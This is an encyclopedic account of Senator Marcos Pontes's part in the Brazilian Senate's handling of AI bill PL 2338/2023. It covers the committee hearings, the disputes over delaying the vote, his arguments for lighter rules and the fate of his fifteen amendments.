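# Senator Marcos Pontes and Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

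## The bill, the Senate committee and Marcos Pontes

PL 2338/2023 is a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) for a general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister and a senator for São Paulo, was vice-president of the Senate committee that examined it. He wanted more hearings before a vote and a text that put fewer burdens on developers, since he thought strict rules would leave Brazil using other countries' AI instead of building its own. He filed 15 amendments, including a replacement for the entire bill. The committee accepted one in full and six in part, according to the Senate's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023). On 10 December 2024, the Senate passed a text written by Eduardo Gomes, a senator from Pontes's party. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the other house of Congress.

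### Where the bill came from

The Chamber had acted first, passing PL 21/2020 on 29 September 2021. The deputy Eduardo Bismarck proposed the bill, and its rapporteur, Luisa Canziani, drafted the version that passed. (A rapporteur reports on a bill, rules on the amendments and drafts the text for the vote.) That version was short and general. In *Parecer*, the Senate rapporteur's report on all the AI bills then before the Senate, Gomes (2024) counted ten articles, which define AI, list principles, give guidelines to public bodies and leave detailed rules to each sector's regulators.

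Digital-rights groups thought this was far too little. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), writing for the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of such groups, complained that the Chamber had used an urgency procedure without consulting widely. They also found that the bill had no means of enforcing its principles, since it required no impact assessment and set up no system of supervision. Its liability rule required an injured person to prove fault, although an AI system's behaviour can be hard to explain even for its developers.

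The Senate did not vote on PL 21/2020 as it stood. In February 2022 its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a committee of eighteen jurists to draft a substitute, or full replacement text, for that bill and two Senate bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the committee, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The idea for the committee had come from Gomes, as Pacheco (2023) acknowledged in the justification attached to *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*. The jurists heard more than seventy specialists and received 102 written submissions. They also had the Senate's legislative consultants study AI regulation in more than thirty countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

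They delivered their report and a draft law on 6 December 2022. Pacheco filed a bill based on that draft, under his own name, on 3 May 2023.

### What the original bill required

Pacheco justifies the bill on the premise that there is no trade-off between protecting fundamental rights and creating new economic value. In his view, clear rules give companies the legal certainty they need to invest. Pontes, by contrast, spoke from the start of balancing the two. At a hearing he chaired in October 2023, he said the law had to be flexible enough not to restrict research and business, yet firm enough to protect people (verbatim record in Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023).

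The bill had 45 articles in nine chapters. It imposed duties on suppliers, who develop AI systems, and on operators, who use them for anything beyond personal, non-professional purposes. If a bank buys software to score loan applicants, the bank is an operator and the firm that built the software is a supplier. Credit scoring was one of fourteen purposes the bill classed as high-risk.

Before the software reached the market, its supplier had to carry out a preliminary assessment, place the system in a risk class and record the reasons. The supervisory authority could overrule that classification. It could also add new uses to the high-risk list after public consultation and a regulatory impact analysis.

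The bill banned AI uses that it classed as excessive risk, the level above high risk. A public authority, for example, could not give citizens a universal score for their social behaviour or personality and use it to decide their access to public services. This ban covered only scoring that was "illegitimate or disproportionate", so its exact reach was open to argument.

The credit-scoring system was lawful but, as a high-risk system, carried extra obligations. The supplier and the bank had to document how it worked, log its operation automatically, test its accuracy and robustness, and check the data for bias. The people overseeing it had to be able to disregard its result or stop it altogether. Professionals with technical, scientific and legal knowledge, and with independence in their work, also had to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment in four stages: preparation, identification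 of the risks, mitigation, and monitoring. The assessment had to weigh the system's benefits as well as the likelihood and gravity of harm, and the companies had to keep updating it while the system was in use. The authority would receive the assessment, and the public would see its conclusions, except for trade secrets.

The loan applicant had a right to know beforehand that an automated system was involved. After a refusal, they could ask for a free explanation, which was due within fifteen days, or thirty in a complex case. They could also contest the decision, have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review. The ban on discrimination also covered criteria that look neutral but put a particular group at a disadvantage. Many of these rights did not depend on the risk class. The right to contest a decision, for instance, applied wherever a system produced relevant legal effects or significantly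 affected a person's interests.

The bill's rules on compensation for damage were much stricter for companies than those of PL 21/2020. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems were liable without proof of fault, each in proportion to their part in the damage. For lower-risk systems, the bill presumed fault, so the company had to show that it had done nothing wrong.

The bill required the federal government to designate a competent authority for supervision but did not name one. This authority would write the detailed rules, work with the existing sector regulators and impose penalties ranging from a warning to a permanent halt of the system. Fines could reach R$50 million per infringement (roughly US$10 million in 2023), but a private company's fine could not exceed 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil.

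The bill also made concessions to innovators. The authority could approve regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under supervision, and could set different requirements for small firms and start-ups. Research institutions, newsrooms, museums and libraries could mine copyrighted works for data under certain conditions. So the later dispute was more about the cost of the remaining duties than about whether the law should make room for innovation.

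### The committee and its officers

On 15 August 2023 the Senate approved Pacheco's request for a temporary internal committee on artificial intelligence, known by its Portuguese initials, CTIA. It had thirteen full members, thirteen alternates and 120 days to examine the AI bills. Two of the full members, Styvenson Valentim and Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, had written earlier AI bills. The work plan in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 2ª Reunião* (2023), the agenda for the committee's second meeting, allowed about ninety days for hearings and written contributions and fifteen for drafting the report. It called Pacheco's text the most mature proposal so far, which made it the committee's starting point. The committee took almost sixteen months to reach a vote.

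The CTIA's members elected Carlos Viana, a Podemos senator for Minas Gerais, as president and Pontes as vice-president, both by acclamation (Senado Federal, *Resultado da 1ª Reunião da CTIA*, 2023). Gomes became rapporteur. Pontes and Gomes both belonged to the Liberal Party, the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro. The party held two of the thirteen full seats and two of the three offices. Gomes wrote the final text and Pontes wanted it lighter, so the disagreement over the bill was not only between government and opposition.

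As chair, Viana called the meetings and decided when the committee would vote. Pontes could chair in Viana's absence, and did so at the October 2023 hearing, which he had requested. Gomes drafted the text and had been involved the longest. In March 2022, when he was a senator for another party, the MDB, he opened the first meeting of the jurists' committee (transcript in Senado Federal, 2022).

Viana, Gomes and Pontes sounded much alike on the general aim. At the meeting of 24 April 2024, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), Viana called the jurists' work only a first step. He wanted a law that protected privacy and fought discrimination but left developers free, and he compared AI with environmental regulation, where in his view every new law is already out of date when it arrives. Gomes spoke of a "living law" that Congress would have to learn to keep current. Pontes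 also wanted constant revision. He proposed separating the technical rating of risks, which would have to change with the technology, from the parts of the law that would still hold in ten years, such as the protection of the individual and support for research.

### Pontes's record as minister

Pontes became the first Brazilian in space when he flew to the International Space Station in 2006, and the Senate's papers still list him as "Astronauta Marcos Pontes". He later served as minister of science, technology and innovation under Bolsonaro. At the April 2024 meeting he cited this experience in support of his views on AI. He said his ministry had created eight AI centres and the next government had added two. He said the ministry had also funded AI projects through an open-innovation programme run by Finep, the federal agency that finances innovation. At the October 2023 hearing he mentioned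 that he had represented Brazil in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international forum. This is his own account of his work, and he gave no budgets or results in either speech.

He did not mention the best-known product of those years, the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2021, but others in the CTIA did. A speaker from Ibrac, an institute that studies competition, consumer affairs and international trade, told a hearing that the strategy still needed a great deal of work before it made clear how Brazil meant to position itself in AI, according to Senado Federal's transcript. Ibrac wanted the Senate to discuss that question alongside the legal one.

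The Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the government, issued Ruling 616/2024 after a monitoring exercise meant to evaluate initiatives and report risks to the strategy's implementation. Its scope included any risks that might arise from regulating AI, so the audit was directly relevant to the bill. Shortly before Pontes spoke at the April 2024 meeting, Viana announced that the CTIA had received a copy of the ruling, and he had it added to the files of the AI bills.

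### How a bill moves through the Senate

The Senate can examine bills on the same subject together. The CTIA had up to ten at one time, with Pacheco's as the lead bill. Senators file amendments, which may change a few words or replace the whole text. Pontes's first amendment, in November 2023, was a full substitute of 22 articles. The rapporteur then recommends accepting, partly accepting or rejecting each amendment, and usually combines the accepted ones in a new substitute. Senators filed 198 amendments to the bill in committee, and Gomes revised his recommendations several times as they came in.

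After the rapporteur reads the report aloud, any member may ask for *vista*, time to study the file, which delays the vote. The committee then approves or rejects the report. For some bills, the committee's decision can be final in the Senate, but Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) marked this one "não terminativo", so the full Senate also had to vote.

The committee and the full Senate can both use a symbolic vote, which has no roll call and records dissent only from senators who ask for it. The CTIA approved the bill this way, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão sobre inteligência artificial aprova regulamentação* (2024). The method is ordinary but leaves no list of who was in favour.

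On the floor, senators may file further amendments, and a rapporteur gives an opinion on those too. If the Senate adopts a substitute, a supplementary round follows. If no one proposes changes in that round, the text stands without another vote. The related bills lapse. PL 21/2020, which the Chamber had passed three years earlier, lapsed this way and was archived.

The bill then went to the Chamber for review. If deputies approve it unchanged, it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. If they amend it, it returns to the Senate, which decides on their changes. The Senate kept the final decision on the text in Congress by passing its own bill instead of a revised PL 21/2020.

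### Chronology

The main steps, most of them from Senado Federal's record of the bill:

- **3 May 2023:** Pacheco files the bill.
- **15 August 2023:** The Senate creates the CTIA.
- **28 November 2023:** Pontes files a substitute as Amendment 1.
- **24 April 2024:** Gomes presents a preliminary text.
- **7 June 2024:** Gomes files his first report.
- **18 June 2024:** Pontes files twelve amendments; the CTIA grants time to study the report.
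- **3 July 2024:** Pontes files two more amendments.
- **9 July 2024:** The CTIA postpones its vote.
- **5 December 2024:** The CTIA approves Gomes's substitute.
- **10 December 2024:** The Senate passes the substitute.

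## Pontes's case for taking more time, and the replies

On 18 June 2024 the CTIA met to hear Gomes read his report, after at least three weeks of failed attempts to do so. Pontes had a pending request for five more public hearings. He said they would fit in before a vote on 17 July, which he believed was the last possible date before the winter recess, and he offered to chair them, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). Viana and Jaques Wagner, the government's leader in the Senate, also wanted a vote before the recess. The disagreement that day was therefore about how to use the next four weeks, although several of Pontes's arguments would have justified a much longer delay.

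Laércio Oliveira, a senator for Sergipe, was among Pontes's allies and wanted the hearings held even before the report was read. He called the AI bill a baby compared with another bill, which had been in Congress for twelve years and for which he was about to become rapporteur.

### A new text and old hearings

Pontes's most specific argument was that the CTIA's earlier hearings, most of which he had chaired, had dealt with the bill as Pacheco filed it. Gomes had since changed it so much that the people who had spoken at those hearings now felt insecure about it. Pontes wanted them to discuss the text the committee would vote on. They would have little chance to do so later in the Senate, since Viana confirmed that an approved report would go straight to the floor.

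Fabiano Contarato, a Workers' Party senator for Espírito Santo, replied that the CTIA had worked for eight months, held ten hearings with more than 80 guests and already extended its deadline twice. He said the Senate would never act if it waited for a text that covered every nuance, and that both the Senate floor and the Chamber would debate the bill again. He had filed many amendments himself and did not think a rejected amendment was a reason to complain.

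Viana, who counted nine hearings, was blunter. Participants in those hearings had already submitted forty amendments, and he asked what could justify forty or fifty more. He suspected that some of the requests served only to delay the vote until the second half of the year, which he called a disservice to a country waiting for a law.

Gomes found it strange that organisations that had taken part all along were now pressing for extensions, though he did not blame people who had only just noticed the bill. He compared the alarm to an old cartoon from the gas-lighting industry that showed some twenty electrocuted people flying through the air around a power pole. He also recalled the early warnings about Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, which everyone he knew now used. He said companies and associations were welcome to object, but each had to give its name and its proposal, and those that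 wanted no law at all should admit it.

The supporters of a quick vote gave different figures for how much debate there had been. Gomes spoke of more than 140 hearings. Rodrigo Badaró of the Brazilian bar association said the Senate had held more than 26, with over 120 speakers, according to Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

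Pontes was complaining that the text was new, so even the highest of these figures would not have met his objection. Gomes's own report described a new text built on Pacheco's bill, with a section on general-purpose and generative AI, rules to protect workers and a longer part on copyright. The new text created the SIA, a national system that joins the sector regulators under the data protection authority, the ANPD. It also replaced the bill's special liability rules with the general ones in the civil and consumer codes. Before he began to read the report, Gomes warned that bargaining over the previous 48 hours had left passages in it that he disagreed with. But he had published a preliminary text in April and taken comments on it, so some of these changes had been open to criticism for weeks.

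His suspicion of late objectors fits some of the people who then spoke, but not others. Marcelo Almeida of Abes, an association of software companies, said on 1 July that he had addressed the Senate on the bill before. But Rodrigo Scotti of Abria, the Brazilian AI association, thanked the committee for his first chance to speak there, according to Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

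### The cost of waiting

Pontes thought a delay would do little harm. In June he said that banks and the health sector already followed compliance rules stricter than the proposed law. In a later interview with Congresso em Foco, he said the same of large companies in general and concluded that waiting would not put the population at risk.

Witnesses at the hearing of 2 July disputed this. Paula Guedes of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, the digital-rights coalition that had criticised PL 21/2020, said that principles and private codes of conduct were no longer enough, because AI was already causing harm such as discrimination and the exclusion of marginalised groups from essential services. She also cited a European Commission impact study, which estimated that only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would count as high-risk. It put the extra cost at close to zero in sectors that already had similar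 obligations and at 5 to 10 per cent in the others. If that is right, Pontes's premise weakens his own case, since a bank that already meets stricter rules would face little extra cost if the bill were passed early.

Strict rules in banks and hospitals also don't protect people affected by AI elsewhere. Bianca Berti of Transparência Brasil, a group that monitors public bodies, described the group's 2020 survey of AI tools in government, mostly at federal level. For 56 per cent of the tools, nobody had considered possible bias during development and use, and for 47 per cent there was no measure of whether the tool worked.

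Others warned that, without a law, different institutions would set the rules. Wagner pointed out that Cármen Lúcia, the president of the electoral court, had already set criteria for the coming municipal elections because there was no law. Badaró listed the National Justice Council, the public prosecutors and the federal audit court among the bodies debating AI, and feared that states and municipalities would make their own rules too. On 4 July, Gomes said that having no law was itself the worst regulation, because it let a few people rule over everyone else without any obligations (transcript in Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024)).

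Pontes saw a risk that a hasty law would soon be out of date. He had said in April that risk ratings must change with the technology. Since Congress cannot amend a law each time, he wanted regulators, researchers, companies and civil society to review the ratings regularly. From the chair on 1 July, he compared a rushed law to a car that leaves the factory with a defect and has to come back for repairs.

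Wagner accepted that the law would age. He thought any balance the Senate struck would be provisional whenever it voted, so he saw no reason to delay. "The best is the enemy of the good and the friend of the terrible," he said. He feared that without a vote PL 21/2020, which he thought fell far short of Gomes's text, would prevail. Guedes added that the text already let the authorities update the list of high-risk uses. Like Pontes, Gomes had argued that technology moves faster than legislation, and he had rejected an amendment to remove this power for that reason.

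So the worry about obsolescence was a good reason to draft the bill carefully but a weak reason to delay the vote. One afternoon of hearings was enough to expose a flaw of this kind in article 32. Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, read the article as requiring a ten-year guarantee from the developer. He objected that some systems change more than once a day and asked which version the guarantee would cover. Jean Paul Neumann of Assespro, a federation of technology companies, raised the same problem but read the article as a duty to keep documentation for ten years.

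### Following the bus

On 18 June Pontes told Contarato, who represents Espírito Santo, about driving through that state at night on the BR-101 highway. Near Cachoeiro de Itapemirim the road was foggy and full of bends and potholes. He used to wait for a bus whose driver knew the route, let it overtake, and stay 50 or 100 metres behind. He said Brazil could do the same with other countries' AI laws, copying what worked and avoiding what failed, and that it was not in a race. He told the story again to Congresso em Foco, adding that if the bus stops, you should stop too, because there is probably a hole in the road. He also said there was no advantage in launching a law far ahead of everyone else.

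Brazil could no longer be the first to pass an AI law, since the European Union had already passed its AI Act, but some supporters of the bill wanted Brazil to lead in particular areas. Artur Romeu of Reporters Without Borders said on 2 July that it could be the first country to give the right to information its proper weight in AI regulation. Viana based his answer on sovereignty. He said on 4 July that systems might arrive already tested under foreign rules, but that Brazil had the right and the duty to write its own.

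The difficulty with the comparison is that a driver sees the bus brake at once, whereas a law's effects appear only after its duties apply and companies have worked under them for a while. Scotti, who shared Pontes's doubts about the bill, suggested watching Europe through its first year of implementation. The comparison supports waiting years, but in June Pontes was asking for weeks, and the Senate could have learned little from events in Europe between 18 June and 17 July.

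Pontes set no time limit on his proposal about the United Nations. AI crosses borders, he told the interviewer, so the UN could set general guidelines and each country could then adapt them to its own circumstances. He thought this more logical than having every country do something different. Gomes had already tried to avoid needless differences when he rejected two amendments that would have deleted the definition of generative AI. He rejected them because the definition matched those of bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO, and a different one would make Brazil's law harder to fit with the rest of the world's. Pontes did not say which UN process he had in mind, or what Brazil should do until it finished.

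### Europe's law as evidence

Pontes also said on 18 June that Europe had introduced its legislation and then had to withdraw it because it was heavily criticised and did not work for several sectors. This was wrong, as the Council of the European Union had already given the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. The senators who spoke after Pontes did not correct him. He did not repeat the claim when he chaired the hearing of 1 July, where he said Europe's rules were already too restrictive.

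Two other senators made weaker versions of the claim. Marcos Rogério, a Liberal Party senator for Rondônia, said on 18 June that Europe had already had to make reforms. Esperidião Amin, who was not a member of the CTIA, predicted on 4 July that Europe would fail to implement what it had approved because of disagreements over how to do it.

Later events gave Amin's prediction some support. Most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The new date would be December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act's bans, which had applied since February 2025, stayed in place.

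A country that legislates later could learn from this not to set a deadline before the standards exist, which supports Pontes's general case for watching others. It does not support his June 2024 claim, because the Commission proposed delaying some duties, not withdrawing the law, and did so seventeen months after he spoke. Nor does the proposal show that the high-risk rules fail in practice, since the Commission made it before they applied. To see those rules at work, the Senate would have had to wait until at least August 2026, and possibly until the end of 2027 on the Commission's dates.

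### What the extra hearings produced

The CTIA approved Pontes's request at the end of its meeting of 18 June, and nobody spoke against it. Viana then asked him to cut the five hearings to three to save time. Pontes agreed, and a fourth hearing followed in September. The official record, Senado Federal's *Requerimento da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil n° 2* (2024), lists the hearings' subjects and speakers.

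| Date (2024) | Subject | Speakers | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Classifying and assessing risk | 7 | Six from industry and start-ups; one lawyer from the national cybersecurity committee |
| 2 July | The bill in general | 9 | Three from civil society, two academics, two from industry, one each from the bar association and a trade union confederation |
| 3 July | Governance, including duties for high-risk systems and impact assessments | 11 | Five from industry, four artists or their representatives, one academic, one government official |
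| 4 September | Self-regulation and good practice | 5 | Two from industry, two from policy institutes, one lawyer |

Fifteen of the 32 speakers were from industry and one was from the federal government. The artists, including the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat, all came on 3 July. Five other senators helped widen the list by filing six requests to add guests. Guedes and Berti both thanked Alessandro Vieira, an MDB senator for Sergipe, for getting them added.

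The committee never held a planned separate hearing on supervision and the SIA. Daniella Ribeiro, a senator for Paraíba, had asked to add Carlos Baigorri, the head of the telecommunications regulator, to that hearing, but he is not among the speakers at the four hearings that took place. The SIA was one of the largest additions to the text, so by Pontes's reasoning there was a strong case for a hearing on it.

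Pontes chaired the meeting on 1 July and also used it to argue his case. He said it was good to vote as soon as there was a good text, but that he personally saw no reason for haste. He was frustrated to be vice-president of a committee that he thought was heading in the wrong direction and hurrying to finish. Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, the founder of the start-up Talisman IA, called for patience and said the bill would hurt Brazilian start-ups. Pontes agreed with him "100 per cent". Some people had complained that Pontes was inviting only big companies, and he pointed to Costa-Ribeiro as proof that he was not.

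At the close, Pontes said that the hearing had shown why it was needed. He said the speakers had been almost unanimous and that, if he were the rapporteur, he would adjust the text on the points they had raised. But nobody on that panel represented artists, workers or digital-rights groups, and some members of the public took a different view in the questions Pontes read aloud. Several were worried about artists' work, and one man from São Paulo wanted generative AI to be highly regulated because he believed it was built on theft.

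The agreement lasted less than a day. On 2 July, with Viana in the chair, Badaró said the debate was probably mature enough for the bill to pass, and Carlos Coninck Júnior of the union confederation CUT said the bill was ready for a vote. Guedes also supported it but asked for two changes that would make it stricter. Neumann found it too dense and costly, and Marcos Ferrari, who spoke for the telephone companies, preferred flexible principles and self-regulation.

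The best support for Pontes's request came from Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo and a member of the jurists' committee. He compared the preliminary text with the new one and found that a list of eleven measures to promote innovation had shrunk to three. Participants in the 2023 hearings could not have caught this kind of change.

### Who delayed the vote

The CTIA did not vote in June, partly because of the hearings and partly because Contarato, who had argued against delay, asked for *vista*, the time to study the report. Wagner had expected this routine step, and Viana granted it to all the members together. On 2 July Viana still planned to hold the vote on 4 July.

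On 4 July Gomes brought changes to his report instead, and Viana set the vote for 9 July, saying he had agreed this with Pontes and other senators. Pontes told the meeting that Brazil needed a law and that the process was going well, but he still wanted it done "without haste". He compared it to landing an aircraft, when a pilot on final approach must be diligent and complete every procedure. Gomes had opened the discussion by complaining about people who closed a negotiation, got what they wanted and immediately started another. He warned that the committee would be stalling, not negotiating, unless it moved ahead on the points already agreed. He did not name Pontes in this complaint, and later in the speech he thanked him for requesting the hearings.

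The committee did not vote on 9 July. The formal requests about the timetable had come from Marcos Rogério, who said on 18 June that he had filed a set of them, but also that a talk with Gomes had reassured him. The longer delay matched the wishes of Viana, the chairman. In June he had insisted on a vote before the recess, but Congresso em Foco reported that he now wanted the bill to wait until after the October municipal elections. His change of position mattered more than Pontes's opinion because he set the agenda. The CTIA voted on 5 December, almost five months after the date Pontes had accepted, and the September hearing took up one afternoon of that time.

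Pontes gave his interview during this gap. The article mentions the missed vote before the recess and Viana's view that the bill should wait for the elections, so the interview took place after mid-July and most likely before the October elections. His reasons had hardly changed since June, but he no longer set a date for the vote. In June he had wanted a vote by 17 July, and on 4 July, by Viana's account, he had accepted one within five days. Now he said that the Senate "doesn't have to hurry".

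## Pontes's case for lighter rules, and the fate of 15 amendments

Pontes wanted more time because he wanted to change the bill's text. On 18 June 2024 he gave the CTIA three criteria for the law, according to the Senado Federal's transcript. The law should not restrict the development of AI in Brazil, so its measures to promote the technology had to be well drafted. It should not restrict the use of AI, because that would make the country less competitive and lead to job losses. It should also reduce the risks to citizens, including discrimination.

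The first two tests limit what the law may do, while the third requires it to do something. They conflict most over the list of high-risk systems, and Pontes did not explain which should prevail.

### The risk of not using AI

In an opinion article for Congresso em Foco, Pontes wrote that not using AI is riskier than using it, because a country that doesn't use it loses competitiveness. He also argued that legislators can regulate only the applications of a technology, not the technology itself. In his interview with the outlet, he added that people can only reduce a risk they know about, so a country that avoids AI will be worse at controlling it.

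Evidence from breast screening, which Pontes used as an example, gives his case some support. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. AI-supported screening found 29 per cent more cancers than the standard reading by two radiologists and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. A health service without such a tool may miss tumours it could have found.

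But the bill let a hospital use a high-risk system if the hospital and the supplier met their duties. Pontes's claim is therefore a good argument against a ban, but it is an argument against the duties only if they are heavy enough to keep useful tools off the market. Vanderlan Cardoso, a senator for Goiás, proposed a similar idea in Amendment 30, which would have made regulation encourage AI wherever it reduced risk or damage compared with other systems. Gomes rejected the amendment.

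### Is all of health high-risk?

Pontes told the interviewer that nobody in Brazil would develop health AI any more if everything in health counted as high-risk, "as it was in 2338". He thought it ridiculous that the label would apply even to software that analyses mammograms to help a doctor decide.

Pontes was right about the wording of Pacheco's bill. Its high-risk list covered applications in health, including those that assist diagnoses and medical procedures. The word "including" meant that the item was not limited to diagnosis, so a clinic's appointment software could arguably fall under it.

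The high-risk list in Gomes's June 2024 report was narrower. He told the CTIA that he had revised almost all the examples so that they would not cover whole sectors. Congresso em Foco explained that the text now tied high risk to specific applications, such as health diagnoses. The list no longer covered all of health, but it still covered a mammography tool. The report was not entirely consistent, since it also gave medical diagnosis as an example of a field where human supervision already kept the risks under satisfactory control.

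The text that the Senate passed in December added the condition that AI that assists diagnoses and medical procedures is high-risk only where there is a relevant risk to people's physical or mental integrity. Tools that neither influence nor determine a decision are exempt. The appointment software would not count as high-risk. Software that marks a suspicious area on a mammogram probably still would, because it influences the doctor and a missed tumour is a serious harm.

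Pontes gave no cost estimate to support his prediction that development would stop. Anvisa, the health regulator, already had rules for software that works as a medical device, and Pontes himself had said the health sector followed stricter rules than the bill's. His better point was that the original list put trivial and dangerous uses under the same duties.

Cardoso made this point more carefully in *Emenda aditiva ao art.14, do substitutivo ao Projeto de Lei nº 2338* (Amendment 126), comparing AI to a blade in a hospital, which needs strict rules as a scalpel but hardly any as a pair of scissors for cutting labels. The amendment would have required the list to take account of the probability and severity of harm, and exempted any system that did not determine a decision on its own. That exemption would have covered the mammography tool, because a doctor has the last word, but also a tool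 whose advice doctors almost always followed.

### Amendment 1

Pontes filed his own 22-article substitute for the bill on 28 November 2023. He said he had based it on the 2023 hearings, removing what was too restrictive and adding protection against obsolescence. Campos Thomaz's *Amendment* (2023), a law firm summary, highlighted new principles, a system that classified risk by probability, and the removal of the rights of affected people. The substitute also had a chapter on promoting AI and another that required public authorities to support training and education. It proposed an interdisciplinary advisory body and a national council with members from several sectors.

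Pacheco's bill classified an AI system mainly by its purpose, so a company that scored loan applicants could see from the list that it was covered. A probability-based approach requires someone to estimate how likely harm is. That approach fitted Pontes's view that risk ratings must change with the technology, but an estimate gives companies less certainty in advance than a list. An estimate can also mislead, since a system that seldom errs on average may err often for one group.

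Gomes accepted the amendment in part. On 18 June he listed what he had taken:

- nearly all of the concepts, foundations and principles;
- the idea of a chapter on promoting AI, and of duties for public authorities on training and education;
- something similar to the two proposed bodies, in the form of a multisector chamber and a committee of experts and scientists within the SIA.

He did not adopt the parts that would have changed the bill most. His text kept the high-risk list, the impact assessment, the penalties and the rights of affected people, although he cut provisions he found too prescriptive.

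### The case for rights and duties

Digital-rights groups disputed that such protections burdened innovation. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) argued that AI would entrench structural discrimination unless those responsible built in transparency and diversity from the design stage. It presented regulation as a way for AI to serve innovation, education and scientific progress. Instituto Alana (2024), which defends children's rights, similarly argued that AI can help include children with disabilities but can also deepen inequality through unfair profiling, and that recommendation systems can exploit children commercially.

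This is a serious objection to Amendment 1, because it is hard to see how the substitute could pass Pontes's third test without those rights. A person who is refused a loan cannot tell whether the software treats people from their neighbourhood worse, since this shows up only when someone compares many decisions, and the bank holds the data. Without the rights and bias checks in Pacheco's bill, the applicant would have to suspect discrimination and then prove it with no access to that data.

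Pontes's side could reply that discrimination was already illegal and that general laws protected consumers and personal data. But Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review only when a decision was fully automated, and it does not guarantee a human reviewer. It therefore gives little help when an official or a bank clerk approves the software's recommendation.

Gomes had heard from both sides before he wrote his report. The consumer association Idec (2024) sent him comments on the preliminary text in May. In the report, he thanked Idec, Instituto Alana and the digital-rights coalition, along with the banking federation Febraban and several technology associations.

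### The other fourteen amendments

Pontes filed twelve amendments on 18 June 2024 and two more on 3 July. The Senado Federal's record of the bill lists him as their author and describes each mainly by the article it would change. The table groups the amendments by the subject of those articles and gives the CTIA's ruling of 5 December.

| Subject | Amendment | Proposal | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
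| Scope | 62 | Reword article 1 | Accepted in part |
| Definitions | 67 | Delete item XXXV of article 4 | Accepted in full |
| Definitions | 71 | Change article 4 | Rejected |
| Rights of affected people | 59 | Change article 6 | Accepted in part |
| Rights of affected people | 60 | Change articles 5 to 8 | Rejected |
| Enforcement of rights | 64 | Delete the opening paragraph of article 11 | Rejected |
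| Impact assessment | 63 | Delete two paragraphs of article 26 | Accepted in part |
| Impact assessment | 65 | Delete a paragraph of article 27 | Accepted in part |
| Impact assessment | 66 | Delete article 28 | Accepted in part |
| Copyright (probably) | 61 | Delete articles 59 to 63 | Rejected |
| Copyright (probably) | 72 | Articles 60 to 64 | Rejected |
| Copyright (probably) | 128 | Article 64 | Rejected |
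| Burden of proof (probably) | 70 | Article 34 | Rejected |
| Governance duties | 129 | Article 19 | Rejected |

With Amendment 1, this makes one accepted in full, six in part and eight rejected.

Pontes had the most success on the impact assessment, where all three of his proposed deletions count as accepted in part, and the least on what was probably the copyright section. Amendments 61 and 72 seem to concern the same five articles, since Gomes had accepted another senator's request to renumber the later chapters. Pontes filed Amendment 128, which concerns one of these articles, the day Marisa Monte and other artists spoke to the CTIA.

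Gomes rejected the broad amendment on rights and accepted part of the narrow one. Article 6 of the approved text gives people affected by high-risk systems the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review. The right to contest had applied more widely in Pacheco's bill. This narrowing fits Pontes's aims, but other senators were also pressing for a lighter text.

### What the tally is worth

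On 4 July 2024, Gomes's revised report accepted Amendment 1 in part and rejected the other fourteen. He accepted Amendment 67 in full on 28 November. The five other partial acceptances first appeared on 3 December, two days before the CTIA approved the report. The minutes from Senado Federal (2024) list Pontes as absent for the final ruling.

The CTIA accepted seven of Pontes's 15 amendments at least in part, or 47 per cent, close to the 42 per cent for all amendments (84 of 198). It accepted one of his in full, compared with 27 of all 198, or 14 per cent. The rulings are not a precise measure, because amendment 183 is on both the "accepted" and the "accepted in part" lists.

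Acceptance in part can mean very little, because the rapporteur doesn't have to adopt any minimum share of an amendment. Gomes counted the principles in Amendment 1 towards its acceptance, but he also observed that all the bills before the CTIA largely agreed on principles. The CTIA accepted in full Alessandro Vieira's Amendment 13, which changed Article 28 to make public participation the rule in impact assessments, but it also accepted in part Pontes's Amendment 66, which proposed deleting the article.

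The tally also cannot show that Pontes caused a change. His one full success, Amendment 67, removed a single definition, and Marcos Rogério proposed the same deletion in Amendment 74. When Gomes changed his mind about five of Pontes's amendments between 28 November and 3 December, he also moved ten by six other senators from rejected to accepted in part, so he was evidently reopening the text for several people at once.

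The approved text also refers to the probability and severity of harm when it defines high-risk systems. In 2023, Pontes had proposed classifying systems by probability, but the wording closely follows Cardoso's Amendment 126, which Gomes accepted in part.

In the interview, Pontes scored Gomes's mid-2024 text at 60, on a scale where zero was Pacheco's bill and 100 was the substitute he wanted, which Congresso em Foco called the "ideal" one. He did not explain how he had arrived at the score. By his account, the text had moved more than halfway towards what he wanted, even though Gomes had accepted only part of Amendment 1 and rejected the other fourteen. Pontes liked some of the changes Gomes had made for other reasons or at other people's request.

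### Pontes and the industry

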